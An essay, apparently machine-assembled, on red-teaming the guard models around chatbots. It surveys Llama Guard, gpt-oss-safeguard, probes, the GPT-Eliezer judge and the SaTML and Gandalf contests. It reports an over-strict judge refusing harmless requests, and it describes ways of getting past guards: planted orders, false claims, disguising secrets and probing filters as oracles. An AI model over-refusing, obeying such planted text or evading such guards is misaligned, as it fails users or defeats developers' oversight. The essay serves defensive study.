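# Red-teaming the guard models around chatbots

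## How a chatbot is wrapped in instructions and guards

A guard model is a second AI model that checks the text going into or coming out of a chatbot and either lets it through or blocks it. Developers add guards because the main model, which answers the user, does not always refuse what it should. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say they monitor requests to Google's chatbot because training a model to reject harmful requests is not yet robust enough. A wrapped chatbot is a main model that a developer deploys with written instructions and one or more guards around it.

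A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its failures. Human red-teamers are good at finding subtle weaknesses but are slow and expensive, so researchers have also automated the search, as Yu, Wang and colleagues recount in *SentGuard* (2026). The obvious target is the main model, but many guards are also language models, so a red team could just as well write text meant to influence a guard. Whether red teams do this, and how far a developer can rely on a guard, depend first on how the chatbot's parts fit together.

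### One message through a homework tutor

A chatbot that tutors secondary-school students with homework is a convenient example because nobody comes to harm if it fails. It may explain a topic, ask questions, suggest an outline and comment on a draft, but it must not write a finished essay.

OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a real counterpart to the tutor, a ChatGPT setting that offers hints and guiding questions instead of outright answers. OpenAI built it from custom instructions written with teachers, scientists and pedagogy experts. The company chose instructions over retraining because it could revise them quickly after hearing from students, and it accepted some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes in return. Students can switch study mode off mid-conversation. The imaginary tutor has no such switch, and its developer has added guards to enforce the essay rule.

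Suppose a student asks the tutor to write 800 words on the causes of the First World War. The message goes first to the input guard, perhaps with the earlier turns of the conversation, and the guard decides whether to block it. If it does, the student sees a stock reply and the main model never receives the request. If the message passes, the software adds it to the developer instructions, which come before every conversation and which the student normally does not see. The main model then generates a reply. It may well decline to write the essay, since the instructions forbid it. Either way, the reply goes to the output guard, and the student sees it only if it passes.

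Developers can leave out either guard or add more. If the tutor accepts uploaded worksheets or fetches web pages, another guard can check that material before the main model receives it.

Output guards have a timing problem because chatbots display their replies as they generate them. A guard that judges only complete replies either keeps the student waiting or lets unchecked text appear on the screen. Checking after every token (a word or a piece of one) avoids the delay, but a few tokens carry little meaning, and the guard has to run constantly. Yu and colleagues' system checks one sentence at a time, holding each in a hidden buffer and releasing it after the check while the main model generates the next. For the tutor, even a sentence may be too little. One sentence about Sarajevo in 1914 could belong to an explanation or to an essay, and the guard can tell which only after several more.

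It also matters whether the output guard sees the student's message. Four polished paragraphs might be an essay the main model wrote or the student's own draft with the commas corrected, and the guard can't distinguish the two from the reply alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company, for a similar reason, replaced separate input and output guards with a single guard that evaluates each reply in the context of the message that prompted it.

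### What different guards receive and return

The older way to build a guard is to write a policy, have people label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under it, and train a classifier on those texts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier never receives the policy itself. It infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common, so changing the rule requires retraining.

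Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained a model on labelled examples and also included the rules in its input. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on part of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's in-house red team had labelled. The labels follow six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Each time Llama Guard runs, it receives a single text containing the task (judge the user's messages, or judge the chatbot's), the categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required answer format. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, a second line with the codes of the categories violated.

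None of the six categories covers essay-writing. The tutor's developer could add one that does, and Inan and colleagues designed the model to allow such changes. During training they sometimes deleted the violated categories from an example's list and changed its label to "safe", which taught the model to apply only the listed categories. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* nonetheless groups Llama Guard with "prebaked" models that have fixed definitions of what is unsafe. That is too strong, because the model can accept new categories, but it is fair to the extent that the model was trained on a fixed set of subjects, such as guns and drugs, that are very different from a rule about homework.

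OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, has no built-in list of this kind. The developer supplies a written policy along with the text under review, and the model reasons through the policy before answering. OpenAI recommends that a policy contain an instruction, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and a few short examples near the boundary, all in roughly 400 to 600 tokens. The tutor's policy might prohibit any text that a student could hand in as a complete essay, but allow outlines, comments and single sample sentences. The answer can be a bare 0 or 1, a label naming the rule that the text broke, or a label with a short rationale. The developer can also inspect the reasoning behind the answer. However, the model is slow and expensive to run, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be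 more accurate.

A developer can also use an ordinary chatbot as the judge instead of a specialised model, an idea that goes back at least to the GPT-Eliezer proposal of 2022. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* gives a template. The software pastes the user's message into a short prompt asking whether the content refers to harmful, illegal or explicit activities, sends it to a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and restricts the answer to a true-or-false field. Haiku runs its own safety classifiers and may refuse to answer the screening question, so Anthropic advises developers to treat a refusal as a "harmful" verdict.

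A probe works quite differently. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes them as its input. In the simplest design that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe holds one weight for each number in the list. It multiplies and adds, averages the result over all the tokens, and squeezes the total into a range from 0 to 1:

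$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$, taken from a layer in the middle of the main model; $n$ is the number of tokens; $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant, both learned from labelled examples; and $\sigma$ is the squeezing function. In a long input, one forbidden request among thousands of harmless tokens can have little effect on the average, so Kramár and colleagues also built probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead.

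Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the main model already computes. The probe in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) has 12.6 million parameters, while the model it monitors has 8 billion. It runs alongside the main model, so the total delay is the longer of the two running times, whereas a separate guard would add its own running time. It can also stop a reply partway through. But a probe needs access to the main model's activations, which developers who rent the model over the internet usually don't have.

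### From score to verdict

A probe returns a number, so the developer sets a threshold $\tau$ and blocks anything that scores above it. Suppose a request to "help me finish my conclusion" scores 0.62. The tutor blocks it if the threshold is 0.5 but lets it through if the threshold is 0.7. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms, where the guard blocks harmless items, while raising it produces more misses, where the guard lets harmful items through.

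Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold by trying values on examples not used in training and picking the one that minimises a weighted sum of the two errors. They give the heaviest weight to false alarms on ordinary, innocent traffic. Another developer could use the same probe with different error weights and get a guard that behaves quite differently.

Language-model guards can supply a score too. Inan and colleagues use the probability that Llama Guard assigns to its first word, which is either "safe" or "unsafe". If a chatbot answers only true or false, the developer has no score threshold to adjust and has to reword the request or the policy to make the chatbot stricter.

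Thresholds also let developers combine guards that need little computing with ones that need more. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe. Text below the lower one passes, text above the upper one counts as an attack, and only the uncertain cases in between go to a language model for a verdict. In the arrangement Anthropic describes, a probe screens every exchange and sends any it flags to a stronger guard instead of refusing immediately, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but does not annoy the user. OpenAI likewise uses small, fast classifiers to pick out what its internal policy-reading guard should examine. This saves computing, which matters because safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of the total in some of the company's launches.

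### Rules and evidence in one stream of text

Apart from the probe, the modern guards described above are language models, which take in a single sequence of tokens. The tutor's guard receives its policy and then the student's message as text in the same sequence, and it predicts what should come next.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Attackers used to slip database commands into web forms, and programmers solved the problem by passing commands and data separately, so that the database could never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation to enforce because, in his words, "there is only ever 'next token'".

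David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score whether each CV meets the requirements of a job. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application. David C uses this to illustrate prompt injection in general, but the recruiter's model is very nearly a guard, because it judges text written by someone who badly wants a particular result. The tutor's guard is in the same position when a student wants an essay.

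Developers try to mark the boundary between instructions and other text. Llama Guard's input has labels where the conversation begins and ends. Anthropic advises developers to encode outside material in a strict data format, so that a stray quotation mark cannot appear to close the quoted part. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the policy goes into a system message and the text under review into a user message. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the company trained the model on examples where the two conflict and taught it to follow the system message. David C regards such measures as an attempt to impose a distinction on a technology that does not inherently have one. They can usefully make an injection less likely to work, but a learned preference for the system message does not guarantee that the model will follow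 it.

A probe receives no written instructions, so the text under review cannot override any. But the probe scores the activations that the student's words produce, so different words could in principle lower the score. *Safety Beyond the Interface* argues that an attacker who cannot see inside the main model has no easy way to find such words.

### Attacks on the main model and attacks on the guard

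A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* and OpenAI's technical report both define the term by the harmful or forbidden output the attacker wants from a model. For the tutor, any message that gets a finished essay onto the student's screen is a jailbreak.

Prompt injection happens when a model treats material it was given to process as if it were an instruction. Anthropic distinguishes direct injection, in which the user is the adversary, from indirect injection, in which an honest user has the model process a web page, email or document that contains the injected instruction. A hidden line in a worksheet instructing the tutor to write out the full essay would be an indirect injection.

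When a student types a message to the tutor, the message is an instruction to the main model, and usually a proper one. The input guard should treat the same message only as evidence to judge. Any part of it that the guard obeys is a prompt injection against the guard, even if the student typed it openly into the chat box.

The student can attack the main model, to get it to write the essay despite the developer instructions, or the guard, to get it to allow the text. Getting past the guard is not enough, because the main model may still decline. The student needs text that passes every guard and still gets a usable essay from the main model, which red-teamers would count as an end-to-end success.

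Developers do not always treat the guard as a target. OpenAI considers resistance to jailbreaks less important in gpt-oss-safeguard than in its chat models because it recommends the guard for internal classification, not for conversation with end users. But end users still write text that the guard has to judge, even if they never converse with it. Anthropic tells developers to red-team their own systems with documents and emails that contain injection attempts, and to confirm that the main model ignores them and that the screening catches the rest. A red team could follow that advice and learn a good deal about whether the guard notices attacks on the main model, without testing any attacks on the guard itself.

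## What it means for a guard to comply

When a guard passes a message it should have blocked, the developer's log shows the wrong verdict but not its cause. The guard may have obeyed an order in the message, or it may have made an unrelated mistake. These problems need different fixes, so a red team that counts every wrong pass as obedience can lead the developer to try the wrong fix.

### Four ways a guard can fail

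In the strict sense, a guard complies when the text it reviews contains an instruction to the guard and that instruction changes its verdict. For example, a student asks a tutoring chatbot for a finished essay and adds an order telling the guard to approve the message. The guard has the policy and can detect that the message breaks it, but approves the message because of the order.

A guard can also accept a false claim about the situation. For example, a student claims to be a teacher who needs a model answer for a lesson, and the guard allows the essay because of that claim. The student has not told the guard what verdict to give. The verdict would be correct if the claim were true and the policy made an exception for teachers.

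Sometimes the guard misreads the text or judges the wrong part of it. For example, a student sends a long worksheet that ends with a request for a finished essay, and the guard judges only the worksheet. These failures also include ordinary classification errors, such as classifying an oddly worded essay request as a request for an outline.

Finally, the guard may carry out the request instead of judging it. The student asks for 800 words on the First World War, and the guard writes them. The guard has followed an instruction, but the student meant it for the main model and may not know that a guard exists. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports this failure in two of ten guards. Inan and colleagues had warned of something similar with Llama Guard. They trained it to classify and gave it no safety training for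 chat, so it may produce unethical or unsafe language if someone prompts it as a chatbot.

The surrounding software determines whether an essay written by the guard counts as a pass or a block. If the software blocks a message only when the guard returns the word "unsafe", the essay counts as a pass and the main model receives the request. If the software requires the word "safe" before it passes anything, the essay counts as a block. A developer can prevent the guard from writing an essay by restricting its answer to a true-or-false field.

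That restriction doesn't prevent obedience, because an obedient guard gives its wrong answer in the correct format. Training the guard to put the system message first may reduce obedience, but it won't help the guard detect a student posing as a teacher. That requires information the student can't fake, such as the account type. If the guard missed a request at the end of a worksheet, having it check long messages in pieces might help more.

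### Telling obedience from a mistake

One way to tell these failures apart is to run the same text through a filter that can't follow instructions, such as a probe or a classifier trained only on labelled messages. Suppose the guard and the filter both block a request for an essay, but both pass it once the student adds an order to the guard. The filter can't have obeyed the order, so the extra words must have lowered its score in some other way, perhaps by making the message look more like the harmless ones it was trained on. The same thing may have happened to the guard. If only the guard passes the message with the order added, it is more likely that the guard obeyed.

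Compliance is still not the only possible explanation, because a language model can lose track of a text in ways that a simpler classifier does not. Comparing the two is also less useful for false claims. A classifier may have learned that messages about lesson plans are usually harmless, so it may pass a request from a student posing as a teacher without accepting any claim. For false claims, it is more useful to ask whether the verdict would have been correct if the student had been telling the truth. An order to approve the message fails this check, because it gives the guard no fact that would make approval correct.

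Some guards also show their reasoning. If gpt-oss-safeguard mentions the student's order before returning "allowed", the developer has good reason to suspect that it obeyed. But the reasoning is not a reliable record. OpenAI warns in its technical report that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not match the policy the model received. A guard could therefore obey an order and still give a plausible reason for its verdict.

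### The controls an experiment needs

One message rarely shows whether a guard obeyed an added order, so a researcher has to compare many messages under several conditions. The guard should block each of these messages when nothing is added, because passing a message it would have passed anyway is not evidence of obedience.

The simplest control is to run the same messages again with no added text, which shows how often the guard changes its verdict by chance. Another is to add neutral text of the same length as the added order, in the same position, because any addition makes the original request a smaller part of the guard's input, and that alone could change the verdict.

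Suppose a researcher has 100 essay requests that the tutor's guard blocks. On a second run with nothing added, the guard passes 1 of them. It passes 9 when the researcher adds a paragraph about the weather and 15 when the researcher adds an order of the same length. (These numbers are invented.) It would be tempting to report that the guard obeyed 15% of the orders, but the better estimate is

$$p_{\text{order}} - p_{\text{neutral}} = 0.15 - 0.09 = 0.06$$

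where $p_{\text{order}}$ and $p_{\text{neutral}}$ are the shares of blocked requests that pass with an order and with neutral text. The order itself accounts for about 6 percentage points, and the rest would probably have happened with any paragraph of that length.

Neutral text can have a large effect on real guards. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that look up documents and attach them to the user's question before answering. The study gave five guards 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages that a search had matched to each question. Three of the guards were versions of Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models with a guard's instructions. The passages contained no attack, and the questions were as harmful as before, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

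On average, the input guards changed their verdicts on 10.9% of the questions, with a range from 3% to 24%. Every question was harmful, so each change was either a new block or a new miss, and 72% were new misses. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing its verdict on 24% of the questions. About nine in ten of those changes were new misses, so roughly a fifth of all the questions went from blocked to passed because of the added encyclopedia text. A red team that got the same result by adding an order addressed to the guard might well have reported that Llama Guard 4 obeyed a fifth of the time.

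The same guards also judged chatbot replies to these questions, with and without the passages next to the question. Adding the passages changed 8.4% of their verdicts on average. She et al. checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

Length explains little of this. A single passage changed some verdicts, and further passages changed only a few more. The subject of the passages mattered somewhat, but its effect differed between guards. When She and colleagues replaced the matching passages with random ones, the input guards based on Llama Guard 3 and the two gpt-oss models changed fewer verdicts, while Llama Guard 4 changed more. Testing only one neutral paragraph may therefore give a misleading baseline. Using several, including some on the same subject as the request, would be safer.

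A researcher could also add the opposite instruction to harmless messages, telling the guard to block them. If the guard follows instructions in the text it reviews, it should block more of these messages. There is no particular reason to expect this from a guard that passes harmful requests only because extra text distracts it. The wording of the instruction might itself look suspicious, so a useful control would be to run the same messages through a filter that can't follow instructions.

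### Why a guard might obey

The argument that guards will follow instructions in the text they review has two premises. Developers build guards from models that follow instructions, and the text under review can contain instructions.

Willison (2022) raised a related worry in September of the same year as the GPT-Eliezer proposal to use a chatbot as a guard. *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* discusses suggestions that developers use a model to check incoming text for prompt injections or to check the output afterwards. Willison admitted that he did not know how to solve prompt injection, but he was very confident that adding more AI was the wrong approach.

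The premise that developers build guards from models that follow instructions is truer of some guards than others. A developer who uses an ordinary chatbot as a judge has plainly chosen such a model. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by further training its gpt-oss chat models. Llama Guard is a less obvious case because Inan and colleagues started from a version of Llama 2 without chat training. When they gave that version a guard's task before training it further, it produced only malformed answers instead of "safe" or "unsafe".

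Llama Guard learned to follow instructions during its training as a guard, which Inan and colleagues deliberately set up as an instruction-following task. It can therefore follow certain kinds of instructions, such as a new list of categories, but it was never trained, as a chatbot is, to follow whatever instructions a user types. A probe can't follow instructions at all, so the argument does not apply to it.

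The premise about the text under review is hard to deny, since most messages to a chatbot are instructions. But the same fact is a problem for the argument, because a guard that followed every instruction it read would answer the student's question every time and be useless. A working guard must already treat most of the instructions it reads as material to judge.

The conclusion therefore needs another premise, that the guard can't reliably tell the developer's instructions from instructions in the text under review. The best support for this premise is that language models have no built-in separation between the two. For that reason, the NCSC doubts in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that developers will ever eliminate prompt injection. But training can reduce it, so we can conclude from the premises only that a guard could obey an order in the text it judges. Measuring how often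 it does requires an experiment.

Inan and colleagues are just as cautious, writing that Llama Guard, as a language model, "may be susceptible to prompt injection attacks" that alter or bypass its intended use. They don't estimate how often this might happen.

### Whether narrow training weakens obedience

A good objection to the argument is that a model trained on one task for long enough may stop following other instructions. A guard is trained to give one kind of answer, so it might treat an order to approve an essay as more text to classify.

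*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) supports this with evidence from judge models, which grade the answers of other models. In the study, ordinary classifiers did as well as language models trained on the same data to write out a grade. The paper argues that a judge model trained on a single task has "degenerated into a task-specific classifier". This is meant as a criticism, because such a judge does badly on tasks outside its training. The same weakness might be an advantage for a guard facing an order from a student.

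In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) directly tested how closely guards follow their written rules. They took texts that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the list, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general chat model, correctly changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard that receives its rules as part of its input, did so in only 36%.

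The 64% may overstate how closely the chat model follows the rules. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B was much worse than DynaGuard at finding violations. Its F1 score, which combines how many violations a model catches with how often it is right when it reports one, was 26.9%, against 56.6% for DynaGuard. A model that tends to answer "safe" can give that answer when a rule is removed without having read the rules closely. Qwen3-4B with reasoning is a better comparison because its F1 score of 55.1% was close to DynaGuard's. It was still far more responsive than DynaGuard to the missing rule. However, DynaGuard is the only specialised guard in this comparison, and Li and colleagues were proposing a competitor to it.

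DynaGuard used its rules to some extent. When Li and colleagues removed the whole list, it labeled nearly everything safe. But when they removed the relevant rule and kept most of the list, it often still flagged the text as a violation. Reordering the rules also lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. It seems to have learned roughly what violations look like and to use the written rules less than it should.

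This is evidence of weaker obedience to the developer, which the developer doesn't want. The tutor's guard must apply a written rule about essays that was probably not in its training, so it needs some ability to follow new instructions. Without that ability, it may be less likely to obey a student, but it will also be less likely to apply the essay rule. The text under review in the experiment also contained no orders, so the results can't show whether DynaGuard would have resisted one.

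Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested inserted orders on models that wrote summaries, not on guards. They started with three base models, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained to follow instructions. They trained each one only to summarise product reviews, using 1,500 examples that contained no explicit instructions. A program then inserted orders into the reviews, with 72 attempts for each of two harmless goals. The three models carried out the orders in about 10%, 11% and 25% of the attempts, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model, did so every time.

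This supports the objection less than it first seems to, because Suri and McCrae had also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same reviews. That model had already learned to follow instructions, and the narrow training did not protect it. The base models may have done better because they had never been trained to follow instructions, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was also far larger and wrote much better summaries, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Even the base models sometimes obeyed, and Suri and McCrae suggest that they had learned to do this from the tutorials and how-to pages in their original training data.

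Guards differ in the same way. Llama Guard was built from Llama 2, one of the three base models. But its training examples all included written instructions, while the summarisers' examples had none, so it probably falls between the summarisers and a chat model. Gpt-oss-safeguard is closer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, because it was a chat model before it was a guard.

### OpenAI's hijacking test

OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard includes a direct test of obedience. The system message forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and the user's message tries to make the model say it anyway. The model passes if it follows the system message. A score of 1 would mean that it always did, so 0.512, the score of the guard with 20 billion parameters, means that it passed a little over half the time. The report gives the scores of the guards alongside those of the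 gpt-oss chat models from which OpenAI made them:

| Test (higher is better) | gpt-oss-20b | 20b guard | gpt-oss-120b | 120b guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting a hijacking attempt | 0.639 | 0.512 | 0.780 | 0.728 |
| Keeping the system message secret | 0.881 | 0.867 | 0.832 | 0.993 |

Both guards did worse than their parent models on the hijacking test, though they should have done better if training as a guard made a model less obedient to users. In a related test, where a message from the developer forbids a phrase outright, the larger guard scored 0.789 and its parent 0.909. The training did not weaken every defence, since the larger guard became much better at keeping its system message secret. OpenAI says that the guards tend to do worse than their parents on tests of this kind and that it does not yet know why.

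However, these scores come from chat tests, which OpenAI ran in case people used the open models as chatbots. The guard had no text to classify, so a score of 0.512 does not mean that a student could overturn half of the tutor guard's verdicts.

It is unclear whether orders would work better or worse on a guard doing its normal job. A written policy and a fixed answer format could make them less effective by keeping the guard on its task. But orders could also be more effective, because the hijacking test asks for a phrase that the system message forbids, while a student who wants an essay only needs the guard to answer "safe", which it does routinely.

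### Orders compared with other manipulation

Kanwat (2026), an independent researcher, has since tested guards while they were classifying. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* used harmful texts that each guard had flagged when nothing was added to them. Adding text that only gave instructions made four open guards clear at most 7% of these items and a fifth guard clear about 20%, while the strongest manipulation for each guard cleared over 93%. The controls included neutral text of similar length.

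The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard was among the four guards that rarely obeyed instructions, so its poor result in OpenAI's chat test was a bad guide to its behavior as a guard, at least with the instructions that Kanwat tried. These guards' resistance gives the objection some support, but it did not make them much safer. A red team that tested the tutor's guard only with orders to approve essays might see a few succeed and conclude that the guard was sound, even though other manipulations would get nearly everything past it.

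The gap between orders and other manipulations is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Kanwat tried only a few kinds of plain instruction but dozens of other manipulations, and picked the strongest for each guard after seeing the results. Most of the guards were also small, four of them with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and larger guards might behave differently. Kanwat measured success at the guard alone, so an item counted as cleared even if the main model would have refused to answer it.

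## Which red teams address the guard, and how we know

Kanwat and Young were studying guards, so they attacked them deliberately. A red team that tests a whole chatbot usually wants to know whether the chatbot will give out something it shouldn't, and the guard is only one of the defenses against that.

A student who wants a finished essay from the homework tutor might ignore the guard and write only for the main model. He might instead evade the guard by disguising the request or the essay, or address it by adding text that he means it to read and act on. If the essay appears on his screen, a table of results will list a successful attack in all three cases. To find out which approach he took, someone has to read his messages or ask him what he was trying to do.

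Some people certainly do address guards, because they have published the messages. For contests and professional red teams, the answer depends more on inference.

### The GPT-Eliezer thread

In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, the cofounders of Aligned AI, posted *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* on the forum LessWrong. Users were already getting around ChatGPT's safeguards and showing off the results. Armstrong and Gorman proposed having a second, fully separate language model judge each message before ChatGPT received it.

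Armstrong and Gorman used ChatGPT itself as the judge in their tests. They told it to play Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, and said that malicious hackers had written some of the messages. It had to answer yes or no and then explain its decision. Of the nine test messages they printed, the judge refused seven, including requests about burglary, tax fraud and drugs, and approved two that looked harmless.

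They expected people to attack the judge. They advised developers to make sure first that the judge could not confuse the user's message with its own instructions, and suggested that another judge could protect the first one. They gave a 95% chance that someone would break their exact design within a week, and invited readers to experiment.

Many readers addressed the judge in their prompts. Beth Barnes posted a message containing text written for the judge, and the judge approved it. A reader called CL asked for a poem about breaking into a house, which was close to a request that the judge had refused in the original tests. CL added some text about the judge, and the judge approved the request. The two requests are nearly a controlled comparison, although their wording differed slightly and CL reported only one result.

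A plain order to approve the message failed when a reader called mjr tried it, and the judge identified it as manipulation. Another reader, Julian Bradshaw, pleaded with the judge not to block his message, but it refused on each of several runs. So a guard made from an ordinary chatbot resisted simple instructions but not other kinds of manipulation, the pattern Kanwat measured in 2026.

The resistance may not mean much, because this judge refused nearly everything. A reader with the username Unnamed sent it four harmless requests, including birthday ideas for a ten-year-old and a comic retelling of *Beowulf*, and it refused all four. A judge this strict will also block most orders, whether or not it recognises them as orders. Its explanations don't show whether it recognised them, because it had to give its answer before explaining it. Another reader, FeepingCreature, compared this to asking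 for an answer without thought and then for an invented justification.

Readers also tested the advice about separating the message from the judge's instructions. One of them, Aransentin, wrote a message that the judge approved. When Bradshaw sent the same message with a mark in front of every line of the user's text, the judge refused it. Aransentin soon wrote a different message that worked despite the marks.

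Gorman disputed that the judge had failed by approving Barnes's message. She sent the message on to ChatGPT, which produced nothing dangerous, and concluded that the judge had apparently been right. That is correct if the judge was meant to stop messages that would draw a harmful reply from ChatGPT, but if it was meant to stop people from trying to get one, it missed an attempt, and ChatGPT kept the outcome safe.

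Barnes replied with a message that passed the judge and did draw out harmful text, though the text came from what she labelled "raw gpt" rather than from ChatGPT, the main model in the proposal. Another reader, Vitor, objected that the harmful text was arbitrary, whereas a real attacker would want an answer to a particular question. Barnes then posted another message, meant to get an answer on a chosen subject, along with an extract from such an answer.

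Anyone who reads the messages in the thread can see that they are addressed to the judge. But the thread gives no success rate, because readers mostly posted what had worked and didn't count what had failed. One reader tried another's message three times and was refused each time.

### Two contests with a model as filter

Contests provide numerical evidence that a comment thread lacks. In *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe a contest they ran at SaTML, an academic conference on secure machine learning. They hid a six-character secret in the instructions of a chatbot running on either GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. Teams first built defences to stop the chatbot from revealing the secret, then tried to extract the secrets behind other teams' defences.

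A defence could have up to three parts: written instructions for the chatbot, a short program that edited its replies, and a language model that edited them further. Debenedetti and colleagues call the last part the LLM filter. The filter could use the attacker's message as well as the chatbot's reply, so an attacker could in principle include text in the message meant for the filter.

The other contest is Gandalf, a public game run by the security company Lakera, in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. It has been online since May 2023 and has had more than a million players. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analyses a special version that ran for just over five weeks in late 2024. That version randomised the main model, the chatbot's task and the order of three middle levels, each with a different defence.

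One of these middle levels has a guard much like the homework tutor's. A second language model reads the player's message and the chatbot's reply and decides whether the player is behaving maliciously. If so, the player sees a stock refusal instead of the reply. The final level combines this checker with a search for forbidden strings and a long set of instructions to the main model.

| | SaTML contest | Gandalf experiment |
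|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 65 teams | 15,448 players |
| Attempts | 137,063 chats | 279,675 prompts |
| Defences | 44 | 6 levels, the first with no defence |
| Outcome | Attackers broke every defence at least once; 35 teams extracted at least one secret; 4% of chats succeeded | Of the players who tried the final level, 2.9% to 6.4% beat it, depending on the chatbot's task |

Counting attempts is a poor way to estimate the number of ideas. The SaTML chats began with only 40,878 distinct first messages, 30% of the total, partly because teams used the same message against several defences. A message that a team sent unchanged to many defences was probably not written for a particular filter.

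The table's figure of 44 for SaTML is not a count of beaten language-model guards, because a team could leave out the LLM filter or give it some other job. Of the three winning defences, one had no LLM filter. Another used it only to restore normal capital letters after the program had changed the whole reply to capitals, because the filter made unwanted edits when given anything harder to do. The third, from the team RSLLM, used its filter to refuse replies that might reveal the secret, but did not rely on it heavily because an attacker who adapted to it could get past it.

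### What the contest records show about the target

Debenedetti and colleagues describe the methods of the three winning attack teams. All three wrote to the chatbot. When a filter was in the way, they got the chatbot to give the secret in a form that the filter would miss or leave readable. None of the described attacks addressed the LLM filter, but they came from only three of 65 teams.

They still paid close attention to the filters, which an attacker can make good use of without trying to persuade them of anything. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the most successful attackers worked out exactly how each defence operated. Some teams also used a defence to check a suspected secret without using up a scored guess, because the chatbot could respond differently when its reply contained the real one. In 2022, a reader of the GPT-Eliezer post had asked whether people could similarly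 learn about OpenAI's moderation model from which messages it rejected.

The rules gave teams little reason to address the filter. Before bonuses and adjustments, a team that extracted a secret scored

$$\max(0,\ 1050 - 50n)$$

where $n$ is the number of chats it had started with that defence in the scored phase. A team that needed three chats got 900 points, whether it had fooled the filter, disguised the secret or simply met a defence with no filter. It could also practise beforehand without any effect on its score.

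The six-character prize made evasion attractive because it was easy to disguise and easy to recover afterwards. An 800-word essay is harder to disguise in a form that a student could still hand in, so the student might have more reason to try to persuade the guard. But Debenedetti and colleagues expect filtering to be harder when the forbidden material is a loosely defined idea rather than a short string, because the filter has no exact text to look for. The tutor's guard might therefore miss essays even when the student makes no attempt to persuade it.

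Gandalf's players had more reason to think about the guard. Each level's description hints at its defence, so players on the checker's level had some idea of the defence they faced. Everyone who played the final level had beaten the three middle levels, including the checker's. With so many players, at least one probably addressed the checker.

But that is an inference. The game counts a success when a player enters the right password, which he can get because the checker flagged neither his message nor the reply. Pfister and colleagues sorted the attacks by technique, meaning how the player tried to persuade a model. The technique alone does not show which model he was targeting, because he could try the same one on the chatbot or the checker.

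Pfister and colleagues tested the defences separately by sending the last prompt from each session to all three middle levels to see which defences would block it. This can show that the checker let a prompt through, but not why. They warn against using the results to rank types of defence, because they had put more work into the strong instructions than into the checker.

Researchers could learn more from the SaTML data, because Debenedetti and colleagues published the attacker's messages, the details of the defence, and the reply before and after each filter for every chat. A researcher could select the chats in which an LLM filter instructed to refuse had let the secret through, then search the attacker's messages for text addressed to the filter. Sending the same messages again with neutral text in place of that text would test whether it had helped get the secret through. Researchers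 could also search the data from Microsoft's prompt-injection contest, which included a language-model judge among its defences and which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) made public in *LLMail-Inject*.

### Builders who attack their own guards

A company that builds a guard has good reason to attack it. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) trained several guards on a new set of labelled conversations. They reasoned that the guards, being language models, might themselves be open to jailbreaks, so they tested Llama Guard and Nvidia's NeMo 43B, each before and after training on the new data.

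They used two published methods that generate attacks automatically. The first supplied 30 prompts, and the second supplied 20 strings of text, which they attached to toxic requests. They report that the first method succeeded against Llama Guard 66.67% of the time before the extra training and 33.33% afterwards. Against NeMo, its success rate fell from 88.88% to zero. The second method never succeeded against any of the four.

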